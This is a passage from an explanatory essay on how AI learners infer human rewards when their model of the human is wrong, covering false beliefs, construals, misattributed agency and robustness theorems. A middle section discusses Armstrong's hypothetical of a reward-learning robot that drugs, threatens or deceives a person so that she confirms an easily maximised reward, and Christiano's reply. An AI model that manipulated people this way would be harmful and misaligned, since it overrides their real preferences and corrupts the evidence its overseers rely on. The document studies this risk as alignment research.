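The learner first watches H perform tasks with known rewards and looks for the T̂ that makes her actions most probable. It then keeps T̂ fixed and infers what she wants in new tasks. A single known task may not be enough. If the task is to reach a flag, the learner might infer that H believes every action leads straight to the flag. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, and in some experiments they also require every outcome H imagines to be one that some action could really produce.

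In a simulated grid world, standard IRL failed to learn the rewards of someone with false beliefs about her own actions. A learner that first estimated those beliefs recovered the rewards accurately. One that estimated the beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. Reddy and colleagues connect this result with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since H's beliefs are part of her planner.

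Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players tended to crash, as though they underestimated gravity, and the software's estimate of T̂ resembled a slower version of the game. For each key press, the software then used T̂ to calculate where the player expected the craft to go next, and fired whichever thruster would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed less. Their average rating of whether the craft carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

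The better landings are only indirect evidence that the estimate was right, because nobody can directly check what a real player believes about gravity. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have made the game easier whatever the players believed. The method needs tasks with known rewards, which are easy to find in a game with explicit rules. Outside games, an assistant would have to start with situations where somebody already knows what H wants.

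### What she had in mind

A person can also leave part of the world out of her thinking. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, describe someone who stands in a bike lane while waiting to cross the road. If she is unaware of the lane but the learner assumes she knows about it, the learner may infer that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

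They call the simplified picture a person plans with a *construal*. In one example, a woman looking for coffee prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. She assumes that all the buildings are locked and goes to the restaurant, so standard IRL infers that she prefers fast food. Rane and colleagues' learner instead infers her reward function and her construal together, much as the learner that watched Alice inferred her reward and her discount rate. They also give an upper limit on the loss from ignoring construals, and this limit grows with the mismatch between the construal and the real world.

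They tested this in mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks with passages through them. In the hardest case, a simulated walker preferred the pink goal but treated every block as solid. She could reach the pink goal without a passage in only one of three mazes, and she went to the yellow goal in the other two. A learner that inferred only her rewards concluded with high confidence that she preferred yellow, because she went there more often. The joint learner correctly inferred that she preferred pink, because a walker who prefers pink and overlooks the passages would take exactly these three routes.

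Rane and colleagues then showed the same routes to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% of them identified the walker's preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.97 with the joint learner's and 0.76 with the simpler learner's, but each correlation is based on only four cases. The instructions had warned participants that people might miss the passages and think a goal was inaccessible. So the experiment shows that people can allow for a misunderstanding when they know what it might be, but not whether they would have thought of it themselves.

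A construal of this kind is another false belief about what actions do, like the Lunar Lander players' beliefs about gravity. The walker and the learner still agree on what the squares are, and both describe her rewards in terms of pink and yellow goals. A harder problem arises when H's values concern something that has no obvious counterpart in the learner's world model. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*. People value things as represented in their own world models, so a learner has to find out what, if anything, those things correspond to in its own model.

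Suppose H drinks a herbal tea because she believes it clears toxins from her body, but nothing in the assistant's more accurate model of chemistry matches what she means by toxins. The assistant could keep serving the tea, look after her health in some other way, or tell her that the tea doesn't work. Each option serves part of what she wants, and her past choices don't show which part matters most. The CIRL game can't represent this problem, because both players use the same set of states S and θ assigns values directly to those states.

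*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes a related difficulty using the example of Miriam, who wants a vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu. A single utility function can record that she values both outcomes, but not that she values one because of the other. If this year's vaccine turned out not to work, an assistant with only those two values would still take her to the clinic. The paper argues that a world model can represent the connection between the vaccination and the flu. The assistant would still have to find out whether Miriam's own world model contains the same connection.

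### An odd goal or an odd belief

If the learner doesn't know what H believes, it can explain a surprising action by either an unusual goal or an unusual belief. In the café example, suppose that the walk has utility −1 for H, a drink there has utility v, and she thinks the café is open with probability q. Her expected utility from going is qv − 1, which equals 1 both when v = 2.5 and q = 0.8 and when v = 10 and q = 0.2. An H who loves the café's coffee but doubts the café is open therefore behaves exactly like one who mildly likes the coffee and is fairly confident the café is open.

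The difference matters when an assistant tries to help. Suppose it could have the drink delivered at a cost to her of five units. This would benefit her if v = 10 but harm her if v = 2.5. The learner could separate the two cases by observing her on a day when it knows that she has checked the opening hours, since q is then 1 and only v is unknown. But it would again need to know what she believed on at least one occasion.

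Rawat and Rust compare IRL with dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that estimates preferences from sequences of decisions, and show how large the ambiguity is. With 10 states and three actions, H's choice probabilities contain 20 independent numbers. By their count, her rewards, beliefs about transitions and discount factor contain 321 unknowns. Most of these are beliefs, because she needs a probability for every next state after every action in every state.

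Economists usually remove these unknowns by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They can then estimate the probabilities from data on what happened. Most IRL research makes the same assumption when it gives the learner the true transition probabilities and supposes H plans with them. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. It excludes the cases of the closed café, the Lunar Lander players and the woman who thought the buildings were locked.

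The opposite strategy is to assume the rewards are known and estimate the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, which assumes a server's reward is 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With further restrictions on the beliefs, a server's choice of direction then reveals how she thinks each kind of serve affects her chances of winning. Reddy and colleagues' method depends on the same idea. Both methods work in games, where the rules give players a clear objective.

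Some newer methods do not require specifying any transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments and decide each time whether to continue. That decision depends heavily on what a reader expects from the next episode, which nobody knows how to specify, so the method learns directly from recorded sequences of episodes and choices. But the records show only which episode came next, not what readers expected. The study also assumes that a reader who stops receives exactly zero reward, which gives the other rewards a reference point.

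An observer who can measure an agent's rewards may still be unable to predict its choices in a new situation without knowing the agent's world model. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this for AI agents whose beliefs about their decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watches them. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and the observer knows how well each works. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that keeps their blood pressure healthy.

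In the original data, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure anyway. Treatment B works for all of them and treatment A works for half. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure, so the AI could believe almost anything about them. It might expect B to work for 40% to 100% of all patients, and A for 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything in the data. The AI expects success rates of 80% from B and 20% from A under one model, and 40% from B and 80% from A under the other.

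They prove that the observer can rule out a decision only when the best result the agent could expect from it is worse than the worst result it could expect from some alternative. This is more likely if the new situation was already common in the data. If 90% of the patients had had healthy blood pressure, the AI's possible beliefs about the remaining 10% would have mattered much less. A learner that watches a person has less information than this observer, because it can't see her rewards and can't assume that her beliefs are right even in familiar surroundings.

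## What the learner infers when its human model is wrong

A learner that overlooks a closed café, or options a shopper never noticed, still produces an estimate of the person's values, often a confident one. This estimate is the θ that best explains the recorded actions, given the prior. It describes what H wants if the human model is right, but R maximises the reward it defines even when the model is wrong.

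### Where more data leads

Let q(a) be how often each action really occurs, and p_θ(a) how often the human model expects it from someone with reward θ. Every action a that R observes multiplies the odds of θ against a rival θ′ by p_θ(a)/p_θ′(a). If the actions are independent, the logarithm of the odds changes over n of them by about

n × [D(q‖p_θ′) − D(q‖p_θ)], where D(q‖p) = Σ q(a) ln(q(a)/p(a))

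D is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how badly predicted frequencies fit the actual ones. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The odds therefore grow exponentially in favour of whichever candidate predicts better. H's actual reward function affects the odds only through its effect on q.

Suppose the observed choices are option B 90% of the time and option A the rest. R considers two hypotheses, that H prefers B by one unit or that she prefers A by one unit, and assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1. H would choose B 73% of the time under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second, which gives KL divergences from the true distribution of 0.09 and 0.89. After 100 observations, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis are about e⁸⁰ to one. R is almost certain of it, even though it underestimates the frequency of B by 17 percentage points, because the only alternative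 fits worse.

The learner can be just as certain when the evidence favours neither side. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set that may contain several values, and need not converge within that set. This can happen when the learner with two hypotheses observes a fair coin. Both hypotheses are equally far from the truth, so the odds depend only on which side is ahead and by how much. After 10,000 tosses the lead is typically around 80, which again means odds of e⁸⁰ to one. If the lead later changes hands, R becomes equally certain of the opposite.

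Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a version of the result for much richer sets of hypotheses. The posterior concentrates near the candidate with the smallest divergence, provided that the prior gives enough probability to its neighbourhood and the set of candidates isn't too complex. Their theorem assumes that the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution, which fits poorly when a person learns, gets bored or changes jobs. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by example that the usual assumptions for correct models don't guarantee concentration when the model is wrong. They extend the result only tentatively to observations whose distribution changes. The theorem is therefore a good guide to what a learner infers from a long, stable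 record of human behaviour, but it doesn't cover every record.

The learner's stated uncertainty is also unreliable. *Variational bagging* explains that the spread of a misspecified model's posterior generally differs from the sampling error of the estimate, so a 95% interval need not contain its target 95% of the time.

*Variational bagging* (2025) traces unreliable intervals under a wrong model to a mismatch between two covariance formulas that agree only when the model is right. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) adds that the intervals can be too narrow or too wide, depending on the true process. Suppose H chooses a drink once a week and has it for seven days, while R counts seven separate decisions. R's 95% interval is then too narrow by a factor of √7 and contains the best-fitting θ only about 54% of the time. If H instead follows a strict rotation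 of nine coffees and one tea, R's interval is too wide. In both cases, the best-fitting θ may be far from H's actual reward.

Some wrong assumptions are harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner fitting a curve to noisy data can assume normally distributed errors and still find the right curve when the errors follow another distribution. By analogy, a learner might misjudge the form of H's random slips and still infer her preferences correctly, but errors that look like preferences would mislead it.

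### The agent slot

The human model has an *agent slot*, a place for a chooser who has a reward function and whose actions reveal it. The model treats whatever produced the recorded actions as that chooser, whether or not it was H.

Suppose the process that yields B 90% of the time is a biased coin. R now considers every possible strength of preference, still with β = 1. Someone who values B by d units more than A picks it with probability e^d / (1 + e^d), and this equals 0.9 when

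d = ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

After 1,000 tosses, 900 of them B, R's 95% interval for d runs from about 2.0 to 2.4. After 100,000 tosses it runs from 2.18 to 2.22. The divergence at d = ln 9 is zero, so the model matches the coin's distribution exactly. R has measured the coin's bias correctly but mistaken it for a preference. If R assumed β = 2, it would infer a preference of 1.1 units from the same tosses.

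The coin isn't a special case. van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, study maximum-entropy IRL, where the agent looks ahead and chooses by a Boltzmann-like rule. They show that one reward function always fits the record perfectly:

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The formula works for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. For the coin, it gives B a reward of ln 0.9 = −0.11 and A a reward of ln 0.1 = −2.30, so the gap is again 2.2.

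Van der Laan and colleagues call this solution trivial and use it as a starting point. Their algorithm trains an ordinary classifier to predict the next action, takes the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, and adjusts them with a few regressions to satisfy a convention, such as giving one reference action a reward of zero. They prove that the estimate improves as the classifier and the regressions do. The proof depends on the record coming from an agent of the assumed kind, but the algorithm would estimate a "reward" just as efficiently from a log of coin tosses.

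### What can fill the slot

Many processes could produce B nine times in ten. R infers the same preference from all of them, even though the people involved would need quite different kinds of help.

| What produces the record | What would help |
|---|---|
| Someone who prefers B and occasionally slips | Providing B |
| Someone who picks B out of habit | Finding out what she would pick if she thought about it |
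| A form with B already ticked, which one visitor in ten changes | Asking again with nothing ticked |
| An employer who requires B in nine cases out of ten | Learning the employee's preferences outside work |
| Two people who share an account, one always choosing B and the other, who uses it a tenth as often as both together, always choosing A | Providing each with her own choice |
| A biased coin | Nothing |

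With a habit, the process that produces the behaviour is inside the person. The same is true of the pilot's reflex to hit back and Bob the smoker's addiction, both examples from Steinhardt and Evans. Neither is obviously the part of the person whose goals a machine should serve. Armstrong has suggested that a learner might even treat the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, as the human and the rest of the brain as complicated noise. Such a model could fit H's behaviour very well if the designers allowed the noise to be complicated enough.

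A learner that applied its human model to a thermostat could watch it switch the heating on and off and infer a preference for 20 degrees. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) observes that most people wouldn't consider a thermostat a true agent, and argues that behaviour alone is a poor test of agency because systems that behave alike can work very differently inside. It also describes artificial agents that try to keep as many paths open as possible and can perform as well as agents that maximise a reward. A learner with a standard human model would have to explain their wandering as noise or as a preference for particular places.

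The form, the employer and the shared account are outside the person whose values R is trying to learn. Records that combine many people raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Steinhardt and Evans point out that internet services have many short snapshots of different people but far fewer long records of one person. In their example, a politician's support rises by 2% after a speech. This could mean that 2% of voters switched to her, or that 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. A learner can't distinguish these cases from snapshots alone, and if it treats the electorate as a single agent, it will infer a mild change of mind that few actual voters may have had.

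Faulty equipment can also lead the learner to infer the wrong preferences. Suppose a household robot hears H correctly in the kitchen, but a broken microphone in the garage turns "leave" into "stay". The robot concludes that H wants it in the garage and remains there, and each further order to leave makes it more confident in that conclusion. Commands in the kitchen may never correct the mistake if H has no reason to mention the garage there.

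Like the robot in the garage, R can affect which evidence it receives, even without any broken equipment. In the earlier example, H takes whichever jar is at the front of the shelf. On the first morning, R has no idea what she likes and happens to put the coffee in front. She takes it, so R puts the coffee in front again to save her reaching. After ten mornings, R is almost certain that she prefers coffee. If it had started with the tea, it would now be equally sure that she prefers tea. R attributes her choices to her preference, but its own first placement determined them.

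The theorems about stable records don't apply to this loop, because q changes with what R does. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study learners whose actions affect the data they learn from, and note that these actions sometimes never converge. For example, if H took the front jar but tired of any drink after a month, R might keep revising its estimate of her preferences.

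### Would the learner manipulate H on purpose?

In the shelf example, R influenced H by accident, but Armstrong argued that a CIRL robot would also have a motive to influence her. A robot that can predict and manipulate H, and assumes she is perfectly rational, can make her confirm a reward that is easy to maximise. In one of his examples, a robot forces heroin on someone, who then wants more. In another, it threatens someone with a gun and asks her to report that she is as happy as possible. A robot with a sensible human model would discount both responses, but one that assumes perfect rationality would count them as evidence that the person likes heroin or likes being threatened.

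Christiano replied that he could not construct any Bayesian learner that would plan this. In CIRL, θ is fixed before R's first action. R's present probability for any θ is the average of the probabilities it expects to hold after hearing from H, so it can't expect an action to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction. If R thinks H's statements always reflect her fixed preferences, it also thinks it can't change what she says. If it knows that it can change what she says, it won't assume that the resulting statement reflects her preferences. He thought designers could get the manipulative robot only by writing the updating rule by hand instead of deriving it from a model, or by making H's preferences depend on R's actions. He didn't expect anyone to do either.

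Another participant in the exchange gave a numerical example. R assigns a 40% probability to H liking heroin, which would be worth 5 to her if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't. In R's model, she reports her preference correctly 80% of the time, whether or not she has been given heroin, so the probability that she says she likes it is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%. Giving her heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so R doesn't give it to her.

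Suppose R also has a second, more accurate model, which predicts that anyone who has received heroin will say she likes it. R uses this model to predict her answer but still uses the 80% rule to interpret it. R therefore expects her to say "yes", after which it will assign a probability of 0.32/0.44 = 73% to her liking heroin. Giving her the drug now appears to be worth 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5 ≈ 2.3, so R gives it to her. This learner holds two contradictory models of the same person, and the participant objected that nobody in the IRL literature had proposed building such a learner.

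Armstrong answered that he had in mind a single, consistent model in which H is perfectly rational and likes heroin only if someone has forced it on her. This would explain why she refuses it beforehand and wants it afterwards. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, his later essay, develops the idea. R can start by manipulating H, for example by drugging her, deceiving her or operating on her brain. If R does so, H pursues one goal from then on, and otherwise she pursues another. The standard CIRL game can't express this as a single reward function, because its rewards depend only on the current state and actions. If designers let rewards depend on the whole history, they can write a compound reward that switches goals according to R's first action.

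Armstrong accepts that a learner with this compound reward is technically not changing its beliefs to suit itself. It is still wrong about H, who has only one of the two goals. In practice it also chooses her goal for her, since it will drug her if it expects to score higher by satisfying the craving than by satisfying her original wishes.

H's choices provide no evidence about that comparison. Suppose R could achieve a score of 10 by satisfying the craving and 6 by satisfying the original wishes. Adding 5 to every reward in the undrugged branch changes the scores to 10 and 11 and reverses R's decision, but H would act as before in either branch. She never chooses between the branches, because R's action determines which one she is in. R's decision therefore depends on the prior. Armstrong considers setting the prior so that the two branches are worth the same, which would remove R's incentive.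 But R would first have to recognise a compound reward, and he doubts that a preference for simple explanations would help. Someone who has received heroin is well described as a maximiser of opioid stimulation, and that description is much simpler than one of an actual human being.

A commenter on the essay said the fault was in the game itself. Both players see the entire state of the world, so that state can't include H's mind, which R doesn't see. A better game would include a hidden mental state that R's actions could alter. R could then represent a drugged H as a changed H, although somebody would have to specify how drugs, propaganda and ordinary persuasion change people.

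Christiano's objection rules out the robot that corrupts its evidence to reach a convenient belief, as long as the designers use the same model to predict and interpret what people do. A team could still build an inconsistent learner by accident, for instance by training an accurate predictor of people's answers and separately fixing a rule for what the answers mean. The objection also doesn't rule out Armstrong's compound reward for learners whose hypotheses include rewards of that kind. The error in the shelf example can occur without a motive or an inconsistency if the learner doesn't know that its placement of the jars affects what H takes.

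### Would failed predictions expose the error?

Bayes' rule doesn't by itself reveal that all of a learner's hypotheses predict badly, because it compares them only with one another and their probabilities always add up to one. The designers can check separately whether the predictions fit the data. In the example with two hypotheses, R expected about 73 Bs in 100 observations and saw 90, which is nearly four standard deviations too many. This shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the error. The obvious repair is to allow stronger preferences. Once R can consider d = ln 9, its predictions match the observed frequency, but it still infers that the coin wants B.

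Another check is to change the environment and see whether H's behavior changes. Suppose H presses one of two buttons, and the left one dispenses coffee. If an engineer swaps the wiring, an H who wants coffee will switch to the right button, while an H who presses left out of habit or chooses by coin flip will behave as before.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) offers a way to use such evidence. It adds the rival hypothesis that the system is a *device*, described by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs instead of by a goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent or a device, and the paper illustrates the method with the paths of an object in a small grid world. In the button example, suppose nine of ten presses after the swap are on the left. These presses are 9⁸, or about 43 million, times more probable if they come from a device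 that presses left 90% of the time than if they come from an agent who prefers coffee by 2.2 units.

The check works only because R assumes that H's reward depends only on drinks. If R also considers the hypothesis that H enjoys pressing the left button, that hypothesis predicts the presses exactly as well as the device does. More environments wouldn't help, because an agent whose reward is ln π has equally good prospects in every state once its bonus for varied behaviour is included. It therefore has no reason to plan ahead and acts the same way under any wiring and any discount factor. If R applied the two-environment method of Cao and colleagues to a coin whose flips don't depend on its surroundings, the results from the two environments would agree perfectly, and R would conclude that the coin prefers B by ln 9.

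Testing for agency also doesn't show whose agency it is. An advertiser who steers someone's clicks is an agent and adapts when the website changes. Addictive behavior also adapts, since a smoker whose usual shop is closed will walk to another. Steinhardt and Evans argue that standard IRL would therefore fail to find some people's true values even with endless data from random hypothetical situations.

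They also describe a case in which a wrong theory makes a bad prediction, but too rarely for training to reject it. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A theory that she enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A theory that includes her goal could be right every day, but small errors about how she pursues it could bring its accuracy below 99%. A system trained only to predict her actions would then adopt the theory that she enjoys boring tasks. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, the system would predict that she would ignore it.

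Bayes' rule scores a theory by the probabilities it gave to what happened, so it penalises the wrong theory more heavily for its one badly wrong prediction. Suppose the wrong theory gives the boring task a 99% chance every day. Its log probabilities add up to 99 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.01 = −5.6. The correct theory beats this only if it gives her actual behaviour an average probability of more than about 94.6% a day. A theory with the right goal but a 10% chance of a day off each day would score lower than the wrong theory. If the record stops at day 99, all the wrong theory's predictions are correct. Steinhardt and Evans think such gaps in the record are likely in practice. A web log might show a student reading course notes for months but contain no trace of the final exam, or of the internship she got by passing it.

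They object to their own example on the grounds that real behaviour is richer than a choice between "boring task" and "something else". A student with an exam to pass studies differently from someone who reads textbooks for fun. She may skip chapters that aren't on the syllabus and work harder as the date approaches, and a theory that includes the exam would predict these details better. They consider this objection reasonable but reply with a precedent from language modelling. Linguists held that sentences have a tree structure, and researchers expected models with this structure built in to predict text better than models that treated a sentence as a string of words. The simpler models predicted text better, possibly because the tree structure matters only in uncommon sentences.

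The precedent shows that the best predictor may leave out a mechanism that experts consider real, but it is one case from another field and doesn't show how often this happens with human goals. The objection is strongest where records are long and detailed, and weaker for the short snapshots that make up most of the available data.

Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward function, such as what the student does on day 100 or when a shortcut appears. Someone would have to choose those predictions beforehand, which would require a fairly good idea of her goal.

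## How large the errors are: theorems, experiments and preference-trained language models

Failed predictions can show that a human model is wrong, but not how much the error matters. A small mistake in the model might shift the inferred rewards slightly or reverse them. Two groups of researchers have studied which happens, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

### What the standard human models tolerate

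*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) compares the planner that R assumes with the one that actually produces H's behaviour. With unlimited data, R learns a reward function for which the assumed planner produces H's policy. The assumed planner is *robust* to the real one if every reward function R could learn this way is equivalent to H's own. To exclude special cases, the definition also requires that, for any policy H might follow, some reward function makes the assumed planner produce it, and that R learns a reward function equivalent to H's when the assumed planner is correct.

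"Equivalent" can mean that two reward functions have the same best policies, or that they rank all policies in the same order. The ranking matters when the best policy is out of reach and R has to choose between inferior ones. Skalse and Abate work out what each standard human model tolerates:

| R assumes that H | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
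|---|---|---|
| Chooses optimally | None | None |
| Is Boltzmann-rational | Any, if H takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximises causal entropy | A condition with no simple description | A wrong α |

An H who maximises causal entropy adds a bonus to her reward at each step, equal to α times the entropy of her choice probabilities. She therefore prefers to vary her behaviour.

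The Boltzmann model tolerates human error much better than the assumption of perfect choice does. If H picks the better drink 60% of the time on some days and 99% on others, R still learns which drink is better. But this only works if the best action is H's most common one in every state. Alice, who put off her paper for eight days, breaks this condition because she usually waited when she should have worked. So does the H who takes whichever jar is in front.

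Inferring H's whole ranking is harder than inferring her favourite. Suppose H likes coffee best, then tea, then water, but often drinks water out of habit. If she has coffee 60% of the time, water 30% and tea 10%, R correctly infers that coffee is her favourite but wrongly infers that she prefers water to tea.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate also found that none of the standard models tolerates any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Their criterion required exact equivalence, but they presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct policies.

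*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far apart two reward functions are using a metric called STARC. STARC first removes differences that can't affect the ranking of policies in the given environment, such as shifting reward from coffee to grinding. It then scales both reward functions to the same length and takes half the straight-line distance between them. A distance of 0 means that they rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart, which is the distance between nearly unrelated reward functions. A planner is ε-robust to another if the inferred reward function is never more than ε away from the true one.

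By this measure, the presumption is false. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the error cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. The theorem holds for all three standard models in any environment where H's actions make a difference.

The kitchen example shows why. Grinding is worth −0.2, coffee 1.2 and tea 0. If H's discount factor is 0.9, the total value of grinding is −0.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 0.88. Suppose R knows that tea is worth 0 and has worked out the 0.88 exactly by watching H, but assumes a discount factor of 0.99. Once the beans are ground, H can only brew them, so her behaviour fits any pair of rewards for which grinding + 0.99 × coffee = 0.88.

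| Inferred reward for grinding | Inferred reward for coffee | Total value of grinding at 0.99 | Total value of grinding at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.308 | 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.772 |
| −9.02 | 10 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| −98.12 | 100 | 0.88 | −8.12 |

All three rows fit H's behaviour equally well under R's model. But at her real discount factor, tea is slightly better than coffee if the coffee reward is 10, and much better if it is 100. If R had assumed a discount factor of 0.901, the inferred coffee reward would have to exceed 880 for tea to be better. With a smaller error in the discount factor, a reversal requires more extreme rewards, but it is never ruled out.

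The reversal is harmless as long as R plans in the same kitchen with the same wrong discount factor, because grinding is then worth 0.88 in every row. It causes trouble if, for example, an engineer corrects the discount factor after R has learned the rewards.

Errors in the transition probabilities have a similar effect. Skalse and Abate describe a walker on a slippery grid, where trying to step right moves her right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives her 1 for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives her −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery grid, trying to step right earns 1 on average under both, so she behaves identically. On a dry grid the diagonal moves never happen, so the two reward functions are opposites, at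 a distance of 1. If R models the grid as dry, the reward function it infers must be at least 0.5 away from one or the other.

Another theorem in the 2024 paper, on small errors of any kind, shows that tiny changes in behaviour can completely reverse the ranking inferred under the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models. With β = 2, an H who prefers coffee by 0.001 units picks it 50.05% of the time, and one who prefers tea by the same amount picks coffee 49.95% of the time. The theorem relies on people who are almost indifferent between all the policies open to them, and they lose very little when a machine gets their preferences backwards. The error looks as large as possible under STARC because STARC scales every reward function to the same length.

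The theorem about discounting is harder to dismiss, since H's preference for coffee in the example was not small. But it too describes the worst case. A learner that favoured small rewards would never choose 100 for coffee and −98.12 for grinding. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided that H's real reward function is among them.

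### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between H's real choice probabilities and the ones R expects, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one. R picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable instead of keeping a posterior.

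The first result is negative and applies to problems with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed actions, there is an H whose choice probabilities are as close as desired to R's model in every state, but for whom R's squared error is more than half the largest possible. The observed actions are also the most likely ones for this H.

Hong and colleagues give an example in which H picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether she likes low or high numbers. Her θ is close to 0, but anyone with such a low θ overrates a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion. When R sees her pick 1, it wrongly infers that θ is close to 1. If the interval is 10⁻¹⁵ wide, she picks a number inside it less than once in a million attempts, so her behaviour is almost exactly what R expects, even though the probability density is highest in that interval. Hong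 and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect precisely the actions that R observes.

Their positive result excludes these cases with two assumptions. The first is that with a correct human model, the data would single out one θ. The other is *strong log-concavity*: as θ varies, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c, both for the real H and for R's model. Roughly, if raising θ has started to make an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Under these assumptions,

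average of ‖inferred θ − true θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the divergence between H's real choices and R's model at the true θ, averaged over the states she visits. If D halves, so does the limit on the squared error.

The usefulness of the limit depends on c. Suppose H likes coffee one unit more than tea and picks it 80% of the time, while R assumes β = 2 and expects 88%. R infers a preference of 0.69 units, an error of 0.31. If R knows in advance that nobody's preference exceeds one unit in either direction, the formula limits the error to about 0.42 units. If preferences could be as large as three units, the limit rises to 2.3, because strong preferences make choices nearly certain and the curve nearly flat.

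Log-concavity can also fail in examples that aren't contrived. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

They also derive limits on D for particular errors. For a wrong discount factor, D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ_R − γ_H| / ((1 − γ_R)(1 − γ_H))

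where γ_R is the discount factor R assumes and γ_H is H's own. This is proportional to the error, but the multiplier can be enormous. With two actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, the limit on D is 360. By comparison, D was 0.027 in the example where R expected 88% and saw 80%.

Experiments suggest that the errors are usually much smaller than these limits. Hong and colleagues simulated people in three eight-by-four grids. A distant goal was worth 3, a nearer stopping point was worth 1, and lava trapped anyone who entered it. Each move had a 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction. R was given everything except the goal's value, which could be anywhere from 1 to 4. The simulated people either underestimated the chance of slipping, which made them too keen on the distant goal, or discounted the future too steeply, which made them too keen on the stopping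 point. As either bias grew, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

They found the same pattern in the video game Lunar Lander, where R had to infer the position of the landing pad from 10,000 observations. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the thrusters, and others hadn't finished learning the game.

For a test with real people, they recorded ten players and trained a program to imitate them. Like the players in Reddy and colleagues' study, these ten tended to misjudge gravity, and they crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then gave R a series of human models, ranging from a nearly optimal player to the imitation program. The closer the model was to the program, the smaller the reward error, and no small error in the model led to a disastrous inference. This is evidence about one kind of human error in one game, and the imitation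 program stood in for the people.

### Why both conclusions can be right

The two groups' conclusions differ largely because of how much R has to learn. In each of Hong and colleagues' experiments, θ was a single number. If R in the kitchen example already knows that grinding is worth −0.2, the wrong discount factor does little harm. R solves −0.2 + 0.99 × coffee = 0.88 and concludes that coffee is worth 1.09, when its real value is 1.2. The extreme answers in the table were possible only because R had to infer both rewards from one observed quantity. Hong and colleagues' first assumption excludes this situation, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward function unless they say otherwise.

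The groups also define error differently. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds for every possible reward function, while Hong and colleagues average over the data R might see. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' measure, squared distance, can be misleading. It is large when all of H's rewards are doubled, which leaves her preferences unchanged, and small when a set of tiny rewards is reversed, which reverses her preferences. They add that a unique best-fitting reward function is rare in practice and that Hong and colleagues mostly don't examine log-concavity. Hong and colleagues concede that their measure is imperfect, but point out that a measure based on performance would depend on the environment R acts in, and that some environments magnify any disagreement.

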